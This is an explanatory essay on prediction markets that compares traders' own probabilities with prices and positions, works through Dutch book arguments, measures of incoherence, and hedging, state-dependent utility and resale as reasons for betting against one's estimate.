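# Traders' own probabilities, their market positions, and how arbitrage acts on the gap

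## What does it mean for a position to agree with a probability?

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts that pay out according to whether a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, inflation exceeding a threshold, or an actor winning an Oscar. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which researchers at the University of Iowa opened in 1988, made the idea familiar with contracts on American elections. Such markets stayed small for decades. In 2025, trading on the prediction markets overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, passed $25 billion, according to the agency's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

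Anyone who trades in such a market has an opinion of how likely the event is, faces a price, and holds some shares or none. The opinion, the price and the holdings can disagree. For example, a trader may think an event has a 60% chance, see a price of 40 cents on the dollar, and own shares that pay only if the event fails. Some disagreements are normal in a market, while others suggest that the trader has made a mistake, and it takes a little arithmetic to distinguish them.

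### The contract and its prices

In the standard contract, a YES share pays $1 if the event happens and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't, so one of each always pays exactly $1. Selling YES at 40 cents is therefore the same bet as buying NO at 60 cents. Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, tells users that its system treats buying one side and selling the other as essentially the same. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes how both parties put up their money in advance. On a trade at 40 cents, the YES buyer deposits 40 cents and the NO buyer deposits 60, and the exchange later pays the full dollar to whichever of them was right.

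A YES share has two prices at any moment. The ask is the lowest price at which a trader can buy one now, the bid is the highest price at which a trader can sell one now, and the spread is the difference between them. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi. On May 7, 2025, six days before the release of the April inflation figure, YES on "above 0.3%" cost 32 cents and NO cost 72 cents. Offering NO at 72 cents is the same as bidding 28 cents for YES, so the bid was 28 cents, the ask was 32 cents, and the spread was 4 cents.

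The price of a YES share is q, and the trader's own probability that the event will happen is p. This probability takes into account everything the trader knows, including anything they can infer from the price about other people's information. The trader's position is the set of shares they hold, which determines what they gain or lose under each outcome.

### Expected profit and the no-trade band

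Buying a YES share at price q gains 1 − q if the event happens and loses q if it doesn't. Weighting each result by the trader's own probability gives

p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × (−q) = p − q.

This difference, p − q, is the trader's edge. A NO share costs 1 − q and pays with probability 1 − p, so its expected profit is the negative of that, q − p.

When there is a spread, the buyer pays the ask and the seller receives the bid. For a small trade, the rule is therefore to buy if p is above the ask, sell if p is below the bid, and do neither in between. In the inflation market, a trader with p = 0.40 expected to make 8 cents on each YES share bought at 32. A trader with p = 0.30 expected to lose 2 cents per share either by buying at 32 or by selling at 28. Fees widen the range in which neither trade is worthwhile. Over the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged whoever accepted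 an offer 7% of q(1 − q) per contract, or about 1.5 cents at these prices. Only a trader with p above roughly 0.335 or below roughly 0.266 would then have expected to profit.

The rule is for a price taker, someone who accepts a price that another trader has posted. A market maker posts prices and waits, and for a maker the band is not dead ground: someone with p = 0.30 can bid 29 cents for YES and hope that a seller comes along. The cost of waiting is that perhaps nobody will. In the model that Bürgi and colleagues build, this trade-off sorts people by belief, with the most confident paying the ask at once and the moderately confident posting bids. If one puts the inflation market's prices and that same fee into their formula, along with the 60% chance of finding a counterparty that they use in their calibration, the cut-off for buying YES at once falls near p = 0.42. A trader with p = 0.35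 does have a positive edge at the ask, about a cent and a half after the fee, but expects around 4 cents from bidding 28. (The model matches orders at random. In practice a posted offer is likelier to find a taker when the taker knows something, which makes waiting less attractive than this.)

"Small" matters in the rule for two reasons. The first is that a large order uses up the best offers. Kalshi gives the example of a market with 500 YES shares on offer at 10 cents and more at 12, where an order for 1,000 pays 11 cents on average. For a buyer with p = 0.115, the first 500 shares have an expected profit of $7.50, but the second 500 have an expected loss of $2.50, even though the average price is below p. The buyer therefore has to compare p with the price of the next share.

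The other reason is risk. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, finds that a trader who cares only about expected profit puts the entire budget into YES when p is above the price q, and into NO when p is below it. Few people would want to risk that much. Manski notes that a risk-averse trader also buys YES only if p is above the price, but stakes less. So the sign of p − q determines the direction of the trade, while its size also depends on wealth and attitude to risk.

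This is also why a trader's position is only a rough guide to their opinion. *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book* (2016), a study that tries to recover traders' beliefs from their orders, assumes that everyone except "noise traders" places only orders with a positive expected profit. Even on that assumption, each order gives only a bound on the trader's probability. If someone buys at 32 cents, we can infer that their p was above 0.32, but not whether it was 0.35 or 0.95.

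### One position through time

Suppose a trader with p = 0.60 buys a YES share at $0.40, for an edge of 20 cents. Later, news lowers the trader's estimate to 0.50, while the market has moved up and the bid is now $0.55. The trader should sell, because selling brings in 55 cents and holding the share to the end is worth 50 cents by the trader's own estimate.

The 40 cents paid at the start plays no part in this. Had the share cost 70 cents, selling would lock in a loss of 15 cents and holding would carry an expected loss of 20; with a cost of 40 cents, selling locks in a gain of 15 and holding has an expected gain of 10. Either way selling is better by 5 cents. For any purchase price c,

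(0.55 − c) − (0.50 − c) = 0.05,

and c drops out. Taxes can bring it back in, since a realised loss may reduce a tax bill, but they do so by changing the amount that selling brings in. The comparison itself is still between what the trader can get now and what the trader expects to get later.

The sale is right because the price has risen above the trader's estimate, and it doesn't mean the trader has given up on the original idea. Even with p down to 0.50, the share would still be a good purchase at 40 cents, and if the bid had stayed at 38 cents, the trader would have kept the share despite the bad news. With the bid for YES at 55 cents, a NO share costs 45 cents and is worth 50 to this trader, who therefore has a reason to switch sides, fees and risk permitting. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) proves the general pattern. When a price rises and beliefs stay the same, traders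 whose beliefs are still above the new price keep YES shares but fewer of them, and traders whose beliefs lie between the old price and the new one switch from YES to NO.

People seem to find the purchase price hard to ignore, and exchanges remind them of it. Kalshi's portfolio page, for example, shows the average price a trader paid beside the position's current value. Economists call the tendency to sell winners and keep losers the disposition effect. *Salience and the Disposition Effect* (Brown and Yang, 2016) looked for it in 2,143 English Premier League matches on the British betting exchange Betfair. During play, orders to sell a bet were 68.1% more frequent when it traded above its average pre-match price than when it traded below.

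I would not call that figure proof of error on its own. The data cover the whole market, not individual accounts, and someone who bought at 40 cents with p = 0.60 ought to sell once the price rises above 60 cents. Brown and Yang say their tests cannot distinguish that kind of reason for selling from a dislike of realising losses.

Stronger evidence comes from the "Cash-Out" panel Betfair added in February 2011, which showed each bettor the profit or loss from closing the bet at once. The panel gave no information about the match, yet bettors became a further 4.2% more likely to sell a bet in profit than one at a loss. Frydman and Wang (2020), in *The Impact of Salience on Investor Behavior*, found the same pattern in Chinese brokerage accounts. Displaying the purchase price more prominently raised the disposition effect by 17%, although it gave investors no new information.

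### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

A gap between p and the price is normal, and is the usual reason to trade. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) derives how many shares a cautious trader wants at each price, which is zero when the price equals the trader's belief. If everybody's estimate matched the price, nobody would trade for profit. People might still trade for fun, and the paper sketches a market that runs entirely on the desire for "action". A trader with p = 0.60 facing a price of 0.40 may be overconfident, and may have good reason to reconsider, but the gap doesn't show that the trader is inconsistent, because the two numbers are different people's opinions.

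A position agrees with a trader's probability p if the trader does not expect to lose by holding it rather than closing it at current prices. This means p is at least the YES bid if the trader holds YES shares, and at most the YES ask if the trader holds NO shares. Suppose a trader with p = 0.60 holds a NO share while the ask for YES is 40 cents. The trader values the NO share at 40 cents but could sell it for 60, so keeping it costs 20 cents in expectation. There can be reasons to keep it, such as insurance against a loss elsewhere, but holding a position that conflicts with p needs such a reason, while disagreeing with the market price does not.

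A position can agree with a trader's probability in two cases where it may appear not to. First, when p lies between the bid and the ask, a trader who already owns shares on either side can keep them, because selling would bring in less than the trader thinks they are worth. Second, a trader can reasonably bet on an outcome they think is unlikely if the price is low enough. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance and buys YES at 20 cents expects the event not to happen but still expects to make money on average. Such a position will usually lose. Bartlett and O'Hara give an example for sellers: selling YES at a fair price of 80 cents loses four times in five, and the one large win makes up for the four small losses. A single bad result is therefore poor evidence that a position disagreed with its owner's estimate.

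The remaining gap is among several probabilities, or several prices, that cannot all be right. Inflation above 0.3% is also inflation above 0.2%, so a person who gives the higher threshold a 35% chance and the lower one 30% has made a mistake, whatever inflation turns out to be. These probabilities are incoherent, and they can expose the person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money in every outcome. Prices can also be incoherent. In Manski's model, which has no spread, the prices of YES and NO must add up to $1. On a real exchange, the two asks can add up to more than $1 without being inconsistent, because of the spread. In the inflation market they came to $1.04, so anyone buying both would have paid $1.04 for a certain dollar.

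### Arbitrage and informed speculation

Suppose one exchange sells YES at 55 cents and another sells NO on the same event, under the same rules, at 40 cents. Buying both costs 95 cents and pays $1 whatever happens. This is an example of arbitrage, which means buying and selling related claims at inconsistent prices for a profit that does not depend on the outcome. The arbitrageur needs to know the two prices, have enough money for both shares, and pay less than 5 cents in fees, but does not need an opinion about the event.

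Informed speculation is trading because one thinks the price is wrong, and it can lose money. Bartlett and O'Hara include trading on inside information and on a trader's own research. Their opening example is a Kalshi market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity brothers bought NO, and the price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. Bezos did not attend, and they were paid. Their information was very good, which made a loss unlikely, but the trade was not arbitrage because their NO shares would have been worthless if he had changed his mind on the morning of the game.

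Economists often use "arbitrage" more loosely, to include buying whatever is too cheap on average, but such trades can be risky. Bürgi and colleagues found that makers on Kalshi who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned an average return of 2.6%, with a standard deviation of 33%. Spreading money over many such contracts would reduce the risk, though they point out that on standard theories of risk aversion, an investor who would refuse one of these gambles should also refuse a string of independent ones. They suggest that the 2.6% may be no more than fair pay for the risk, in which case a well-informed investor could see the mispricing and reasonably leave it alone. Risk aversion is no reason to pass up a certain profit of 5 cents on 95. A trader who does so is usually short of cash, unaware of the second price, or worried that the two contracts are not quite the same.

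## Why is it incoherent to hold a position against your own estimate?

A probability is an opinion and a position is a set of claims to money, so showing that the two can conflict takes an argument. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, independently supplied one in the 1920s and 1930s. Both connected a person's degrees of belief with the bets that person will take, and saw that someone who bets at certain combinations of prices will lose money whatever happens. A single trade against one's own estimate is a different kind of mistake because it does not guarantee a loss, although a second trade can make one certain.

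### Beliefs as betting prices

Ramsey wrote in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that the usual way to measure a belief is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept. He thought this sound but inexact, because an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people enjoy betting and others dislike it. So he began with preferences among gambles, measured the payoffs in what he called "ultimate values" instead of money, and laid down rules for consistent preferences, such as that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. From these rules he derived numerical degrees of belief and showed that they obey the laws of probability.

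According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a person who breaks the laws of probability is open to a sure loss, and philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant to prove by it.

De Finetti's *Foresight* (1937) starts with a bet. A person names a price for a claim on an event, and an opponent then decides how large the claim is and which of them buys it. If the person thinks the event is 45% likely but names 65 cents, the opponent can sell her YES shares at 65 cents that she values at 45. If she names 30 cents, the opponent can buy the shares from her at 30. The only price at which she expects no loss, whichever side the opponent picks, is 45 cents.

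De Finetti defined a person's probability as the price at which they are willing to bet, so by his definition nobody can hold a position against their own estimate. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, quotes him saying that a magnitude without such a definition stays at "the level of verbal diarrhoea". On this view, a trader who willingly pays 65 cents has a probability of at least 65%, and if she says 45% she is misreporting it.

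Christensen rejects the definition. He argues that a strong belief normally leads to certain preferences but may fail to, just as it may fail to lead to other beliefs that follow from it. That seems right, and if such failures were impossible, there would be no fault here to explain. Ramsey also moved away from reading his theory as psychology. His 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, treats probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

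### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out three laws of probability: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and when A and B cannot both happen, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their separate probabilities. By the Dutch book theorem, if someone's betting prices break one of these laws, there is a set of bets at those prices that loses them money in every outcome.

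The simplest case is an event and its negation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person gives each a probability of 0.51, and so will pay 51 cents for a YES share and 51 cents for a NO share.

| | Event happens | Event fails |
|---|---|---|
| YES share bought at $0.51 | +$0.49 | −$0.51 |
| NO share bought at $0.51 | −$0.51 | +$0.49 |
| Both together | −$0.02 | −$0.02 |

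If her prices for YES and NO, a and b, add up to more than $1, the bookmaker sells her both shares. She pays a + b for shares that return exactly $1, so she loses a + b − 1. If the prices add up to less than $1, the bookmaker buys both shares from her, and she loses 1 − a − b.

The general case for "A or B" works the same way. Suppose she prices A at a, B at b, and "A or B" at r, where r is higher than a + b. She buys the combined bet for r and sells the two separate ones for a + b. She pays out on the separate bets whatever she collects on the combined one, so she loses r − a − b. If r is too low, she makes the opposite trades. Someone who prices a logical truth below $1 will sell a bet for less than the dollar she is certain to pay out on it. Someone who sets a negative price will pay another person to accept a bet on which that person cannot lose money.

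This proves little so far, because coherent people might be open to sure losses too. Hájek compares it to warning people that if they break a rule they will eventually die, which is equally true of those who keep it. Kemeny and Lehman separately proved the converse in 1955: prices that obey the laws of probability never allow a Dutch book. For a finite set of bets, this is because each bet at the person's own price has an expected profit of zero by her own probabilities, so the whole set does too. A set that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected profit, so no such set exists.

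Coherence offers only modest protection, though. A coherent person can still be badly wrong. They can even be certain that a candidate will win and pay a full dollar for a YES share, a bet that can lose money but can't make any. In 1955, Shimony proposed a stricter standard that reserves certainty for what the evidence logically entails. Hájek notes that this standard conflicts with the usual account of learning, in which people become certain of what they have observed.

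### Buying at 65 cents with a probability of 45%

A trader thinks an event has a 45% chance and buys a YES share at $0.65. Her probabilities, 45% for the event and 55% against it, are coherent. But her edge is 0.45 − 0.65 = −0.20, so she expects to lose 20 cents a share, though she will gain 35 cents if the event happens. Nobody could tell from the purchase alone that anything was wrong, because a trader who put the chance at 70% would have placed the same order.

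Her loss becomes certain only if she also trades on the 45%. Suppose the counterparty who sold her the share now offers to buy one at $0.46. She thinks a share is worth $0.45, so she accepts, expecting to gain a cent.

| | Event happens | Event fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buys YES at $0.65 | +$0.35 | −$0.65 |
| Sells YES at $0.46 | −$0.54 | +$0.46 |
| Both together | −$0.19 | −$0.19 |

The counterparty keeps 19 cents whatever happens, and can repeat the trades for as long as she accepts both prices. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, sees this simple strategy behind Dutch books generally, in which the bettor sells a person something at the higher of the person's two prices and buys it, or its equivalent, back at the lower.

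Once she owns the share, selling it at 46 cents is better by her own estimate than keeping it, because a sure loss of 19 cents is slightly better than an expected loss of 20. Her mistake was buying the share, even though selling it makes the loss certain. Hájek makes the same point with larger numbers, preferring the sure loss of a penny to a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Whether somebody can make a Dutch book against a trader is therefore a poor test of how bad her position is.

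The charge of incoherence also depends on one person making both trades while holding one opinion. Two people could make them without any mistake. Someone with p = 0.70 buys at 65, someone with p = 0.40 sells at 46, and a market maker who has posted both prices keeps the difference. Similarly, if the trader had p = 0.70 when she bought, and bad news lowered her estimate to 0.45 before she sold, she would lose the same 19 cents but would have acted reasonably throughout. Hájek reports a comparison that Christensen drew in 1991 with a husband and wife whose opinions differ. A bookmaker could make a Dutch book against the couple, but neither of them need be irrational.

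A *plan* for changing her mind, however, can expose a trader to a certain loss. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the next poll will favour her candidate and that, if it does, the candidate has a 60% chance of winning. But after a favourable poll, she habitually moves her estimate only to 50%. The bookmaker sells her a YES share for 60 cents, to be refunded if the poll is unfavourable. If the poll is favourable, she sells the share back for 50 cents. To make her loss certain, the bookmaker also sells her a side bet that pays 10 cents if the poll is favourable. She pays 5 cents for it, a fair price by her estimate. If the poll is favourable, she loses 10 cents on the share and makes 5 on the side bet. If it is unfavourable, she gets her 60 cents back but loses the side bet, so she is down 5 cents in both cases.

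David Lewis proved that every rule for revising probabilities except conditionalization allows a book of this kind. Under conditionalization, when you learn something, you adopt the probabilities you had already assigned on the supposition that it was true. According to Hájek, philosophers accept this argument less widely than the one about bets placed at a single time, partly because people are plainly allowed to revise their betting prices when the world has changed.

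### Refusing the bets, or valuing them together

Most people never meet a bookmaker who wants to exploit their opinions, and anyone who sees a Dutch book coming can decline it. Hájek likens the risk to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which is hardly a reason to stay away. This is a convincing reply to the claim that incoherent people are in financial danger, but it is less convincing about someone who has already chosen to trade. Her counterparty need not know her opinions or mean her any harm. Hájek points out that someone incompetent could sell her the losing combination of bets by accident.

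A trader can decline some bets and still be coherent. De Finetti required one price for buying and selling, but a trader may be willing to buy only at 40 cents or less and to sell only at 60 cents or more. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a paper on language models, restates Peter Walley's 1991 condition for such cases. The trader avoids a sure loss exactly when one can choose a number for each event, no lower than her buying price and no higher than her selling price, so that together the numbers obey the laws of probability. Buying at 40 and selling at 60 meets this condition, but buying at 65 and selling at 46 does not, because no number is both at least 0.65 and at most 0.46.

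The theorem also requires that a set of bets be worth the sum of the separate bets' values. In one of Hájek's examples, someone needs bus fare, and two bets that each pay less than the fare may be almost worthless to her separately but valuable together. Placing one bet can also change the value of another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but becoming less sure of her mood once he has bet on Labour, because she hates his betting on politics.

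The bus fare example shows why buying against one's own estimate can be reasonable. If a trader has 65 cents and needs a dollar to get home tonight, a 45% chance of a dollar is more useful to her than 65 cents, which won't cover the fare. (Hedging and plans to resell can also be reasons to buy.) But a trader who bought the share for this reason would refuse to sell it for 46 cents, which won't cover the fare either. Making both trades leaves her with no share and 19 cents less, and it is hard to think of anyone who would want that result.

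One could try to save the general theorem by stating the bets in units of utility, so that their values add up by construction. Hájek doubts that the Dutch book argument would then add anything, because utility is usually defined by a theorem like Ramsey's, which already derives probabilities from consistent preferences.

### Is the fault in the beliefs?

Even if incoherent people did lose money, that would not by itself show that their beliefs were defective. Hájek retells Christensen's story of a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability. It would be unwise to have incoherent beliefs in such a country, but the threat of torture would not show whether anything was wrong with them as beliefs.

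Armendt, who follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms here, answers that the loss of money only illustrates the fault. Someone who pays $1.02 for a certain dollar is at fault because she values the same thing at $1.02 when it comes as two bets and at $1 when it comes as a dollar. Ramsey had called it absurd that a choice should "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". Armendt calls it "divided-mind inconsistency" when someone gives the same thing two valuations at the same time and each guides her choices. He considers this a flaw, but one that may be minor or may be outweighed by a large enough reward.

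Hájek points out that a person who prices two logically equivalent descriptions differently may simply have failed to notice that they are equivalent. That would be an oversight in logic, which is perhaps not the same as a contradiction. The difficulty is real for someone with complicated opinions about dozens of related events, but it hardly arises for the trader who buys at 65 cents and sells at 46, because she trades the same share under the same name.

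Christensen has a deeper objection. Imagine beings who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them were more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, something would be wrong with its beliefs, and it would be strange to blame preferences it doesn't have. His own version of the argument therefore leaves out the willingness to bet. He proposes that a degree of belief of two-thirds "sanctions as fair" a bet at odds of 2 to 1, meaning that, other things being equal, a person with that belief should judge the bet fair, whether or not she would take it. If a set of beliefs sanctions odds that together guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the beliefs. He does not offer this as a conclusive proof, and Hájek reports Vineberg's complaint that "sanctioning as fair" is vague and that attempts to make it precise bring preferences back in.

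The trader with p = 0.45 has a different fault on each of these readings. On Armendt's, she is inconsistent as soon as she is willing to trade at both prices. On Christensen's, her beliefs are in order and support a price of 45 cents, not 65, but she fails to act on them. Christensen's reading seems better for someone who buys once and never sells. It also implies that she can correct the fault either by changing her position or by finding that she doesn't really believe 45%.

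Other philosophers defend the laws of probability by appealing to accuracy instead of bets. Christensen mentions Jim Joyce's work on this, and Dragonevskiy extends a related theorem by Predd and colleagues that uses the squared error of a forecast, known as the Brier score. For the person with 0.51 on an event and 0.51 on its negation, the squared errors add up to 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whichever happens. Had she given each 0.50, they would have added up to 0.5000. The improvement is tiny, but she gets it in every outcome. Every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent replacement with a lower total error in every outcome. This seems a more direct answer to the Thought Police than either reading of the Dutch book, because people want their beliefs to be accurate whether or not they bet on them.

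### The guaranteed gain

In *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005), Hájek describes another gap. If a person regards her prices as fair for both buying and selling, she should be as willing to reverse all the bets in a Dutch book as to accept them. The person with 0.51 on both sides could sell a YES share and a NO share for a total of $1.02 and later pay out $1, for a certain gain of 2 cents. So incoherence allows guaranteed gains as well as guaranteed losses, and the theorem by itself gives no reason to worry more about the losses.

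His solution is to count bets that are better than fair as well as those that are exactly fair, since a reasonable person would accept both. Coherent people can then have guaranteed gains too, such as the 5 cents an arbitrageur makes by buying YES at 55 cents and NO at 40, but only incoherent people can have guaranteed losses. Including better-than-fair bets also suits a market, where a trader who would pay 51 cents is happy to pay 48.

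### People who cannot be fully coherent

Nobody with opinions about hundreds of connected events can check all of them against each other. Dragonevskiy cites the standard result that deciding whether a set of probabilities is fully coherent is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of claims grows. Checking every pair or group of three related claims is much easier. People who will never be fully coherent may still want to know how incoherent they are.

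The size of the sure loss doesn't measure how incoherent someone is, because a bookmaker can double it by doubling the stakes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) therefore divide the guaranteed loss by a measure of how much betting it took. In the version that Dragonevskiy uses, an opponent may buy and sell at most one share in total, across all the claims, and the degree of incoherence is the largest profit the opponent can guarantee. The person with 0.51 and 0.51 scores 0.01, since the opponent sells her half a share of each. Someone who gives inflation above 0.3% a 35% chance and inflation above 0.2% only 30% scores 0.025. The score also equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, measured by the largest change to any one of them. That distance is one percentage point in the first example and 2.5 in the second, where both probabilities move to 32.5%. The prices of 65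 and 46 cents score 0.095 if they are counted as two probabilities for one event.

Other ways of scaling the loss can rank people differently. Suppose Ann gives each of three candidates, one of whom must win, a 35% chance, while Ben gives an event and its negation 52% each. If each buys one share in every outcome at those prices, and the winning share pays $1, Ann spends $1.05 on three shares and loses 5 cents, while Ben spends $1.04 on two and loses 4 cents. Ben loses more per share, but Ann loses more per dollar spent.

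Dragonevskiy's score also depends only on the worst mistake, because the opponent puts the whole stake there. Someone who makes Ben's mistake about a hundred unrelated events scores 0.02, the same as Ben. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the Overall Incoherence of Credence Functions*, argues that a measure should capture how incoherent a person is overall, which seems more useful to somebody trying to improve. Dragonevskiy also shows that partial improvement helps, since moving to the nearest probabilities that pass only the easy checks, on small groups of claims, lowers the total squared error in every outcome.

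*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) relaxes the standard of coherence to handle claims that calculation could settle but hasn't yet, such as whether some very distant digit of π is a 7. Full coherence over mathematical truths requires a probability of 0 or 1 for this claim, while a sensible person who hasn't done the calculation says 10%. The paper describes a reasoner who posts a price for every such claim each day and revises the prices as proofs come in. The reasoner meets the relaxed standard if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Prices that meet this standard can be incoherent on any particular day, but become coherent in the limit.

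The standard allows any finite number of mistakes, so a single purchase at 65 cents and sale at 46 would not violate it. A reasoner does violate it if its price for one unsettled claim alternates between 65 and 46 cents indefinitely, because a trader can sell on the high days and buy back on the low ones, gaining 19 cents each time with almost no computing.

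## When can a position against your estimate be reasonable?

A trader who gives an event a 30% chance and pays 35 cents for a YES share expects to lose 5 cents on it. That calculation leaves out what else she owns, what she plans to do with the share next week, and any reason she had for buying it other than the dollar it may pay. These can make the purchase sensible, though usually only up to a certain size or for a certain time.

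### Insurance

Suppose the event is a new tariff, and the trader runs a shop that would lose $10,000 if it passed. She can buy 10,000 YES shares for $3,500.

| | Tariff passes (30%) | Tariff fails (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop alone | −$10,000 | $0 | −$3,000 |
| Shop and 10,000 YES shares | −$3,500 | −$3,500 | −$3,500 |

The shares cost her $500 on average and remove all the uncertainty. People buy fire insurance on similar terms.

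Whether $500 is too much depends on how badly she would miss the $10,000. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as a person's wealth rises. On that assumption, she should buy another share as long as

0.30 × 0.65 / (wealth if the tariff passes) > 0.70 × 0.35 / (wealth if it fails).

If she has $40,000 in all, the tariff would leave her with $30,000 without insurance. She should buy only about 1,980 shares, which cost around $690. Insuring the whole loss at this price would be worse for her than not insuring at all. If she has only $12,000, the tariff would leave her with $2,000 without insurance, so she should buy about 8,100 shares.

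Hedging therefore justifies only some purchases at 35 cents, and only while the risk lasts. If she sells the shop, she should also sell the shares at any bid above 30 cents.

### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome

The shopkeeper pays extra because a dollar would be more useful to her if the tariff passed. Suppose, more generally, that an extra dollar is worth k times as much to a trader if the event happens as if it fails. For a small purchase, she gains on balance when p × k × (1 − q) is greater than (1 − p) × q, so the most she should pay is

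kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With p = 0.30, this is 46 cents if k is 2 and 18 cents if k is one half. Someone who treated her top price as her probability would be badly wrong in both cases.

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses the standard example of a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose he is a surgeon and puts her chances at 50%. If her death would halve the value of every dollar to him, he would pay up to 67 cents for a share that pays $1 if she lives. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he would pay almost a dollar, which would make him look certain that the operation will succeed.

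In another version, grief would make him more cautious, so that a prize of x dollars is worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. He can choose between a bet that the operation fails, which he thinks has a 50% chance, and a bet that it succeeds and a one-in-five lottery also comes up, which has a 10% chance. With a prize of $100 he prefers the second bet (10 against 5 in expected value to him), and with a prize of $9 he prefers the first (1.5 against 0.9). So his choices don't consistently show which event he thinks is more likely.

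Strong feelings about an outcome can push a trader in either direction. Baccelli imagines a political expert who expects a candidate to win but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that no payoff could matter to her afterwards. She would pay nothing for YES. The economist Noah Smith, in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), suggests that he might bet on Sarah Palin winning the presidency, so that the payout would partly compensate for his sadness if she did. Both dislike the candidate, yet they would make opposite trades, so a trader who explains her position by her feelings about the result has to say whether it would make money more or less useful to her.

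De Finetti hoped to avoid these problems by keeping bets small. *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* (Kadane and Winkler, 1987) shows that small bets are not enough, because the person's fortune must also be independent of the event. The shopkeeper with $40,000 would pay up to 36 cents for a single share. The share hardly affects her wealth, but the tariff, if it passes, would change her wealth enough to make a dollar worth a third more to her.

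In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), Kadane and Winkler compared three ways of finding out an expert's probability: offering a choice of lotteries, paying for accuracy under a scoring rule, and asking for a price on a note that pays if the event happens, much like a YES share. All three work for an expert who values every dollar equally. For other experts, the lotteries work if the expert has no other stake in the event, and the other two methods work if the payments are also very small. The most extreme results came from an example with a market at equilibrium.

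A trader's market position can make her betting odds differ from her own probability. Suppose a cautious trader with p = 0.60 buys YES at 40 cents until she wants no more. The next share is now worth exactly 40 cents to her, because the shares she already holds would make her richer if the event happened, and an extra dollar would then matter less to her. Her betting odds at that point would match the market's 40% rather than her own 60%.

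### Buying to resell

John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. A sensible contestant ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will pick, knowing that they are guessing too. Likewise, an investor may pay more for a stock than she thinks it is worth if she expects someone else to pay even more.

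*Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) gives an example in which a stock pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing each period, and a dollar next period is worth 75 cents now. Two groups of investors disagree about the chance that the stock will pay a dividend next period. After a period with no dividend, the first group puts the chance at 1/2 and the second at 1/3. After a period with a dividend, the first group puts it at 1/3 and the second at 3/4. If they had to hold the stock forever, they would value it as follows:

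| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| First group | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Second group | $1.45 | $1.91 |

The first group can have reason to buy the stock even though the second group values it more highly in both situations. A member of the first group can buy after a period with no dividend, wait for the next $1 dividend, collect it, and sell to the second group, by then more optimistic, for $1.91. Allowing for the wait, this plan is worth 0.6 × $2.91, or about $1.75, well above the $1.45 that the second group would pay to hold the stock. The second group can then plan to sell back to the first, which raises the price again. Neither group can gain from such plans once the price is about $1.85 after no dividend and $2.08 after a dividend. Both prices are higher than anyone would pay to hold the stock forever.

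Pessimists in the model can't bet against the stock because short sales are forbidden, but on a prediction market they can buy NO. Harrison and Kreps believe the same behaviour would persist if short sales were possible, but would be harder to see.

Suppose there is a debate next week, and the trader with p = 0.30 thinks it will change no votes. She sees a 60% chance that other traders will overreact and bid 50 cents, and a 40% chance that the bid will fall to 20 cents. She plans to sell if the bid reaches 50 cents and otherwise keep the share, which she would still value at 30 cents. Her plan is worth 0.6 × $0.50 + 0.4 × $0.30 = $0.42, so paying 35 cents for the share makes sense.

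But under this plan she must sell if the bid reaches 50 cents, and she needs time to find a buyer. Harrison and Kreps point out that the speculation they describe disappears when only one period remains, and a prediction-market contract, unlike a stock, always has a last period. Someone who pays 35 cents just before the result, with nobody left to sell to, can't justify the price by the prospect of reselling.

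### The event and the settlement

A trader can reasonably take a position against her estimate of an event when she thinks the exchange's rules may settle the contract differently from how she would. Suppose she puts the event at 30%, is sure that the exchange will pay YES if it happens, and sees a 10% chance that loose wording will lead it to pay YES even if it doesn't. Her probability that YES pays is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37, so 35 cents is a good price for it. Buying at that price is consistent with her 30% estimate of the event, because the relevant comparison is between the price and her probability that the contract pays.

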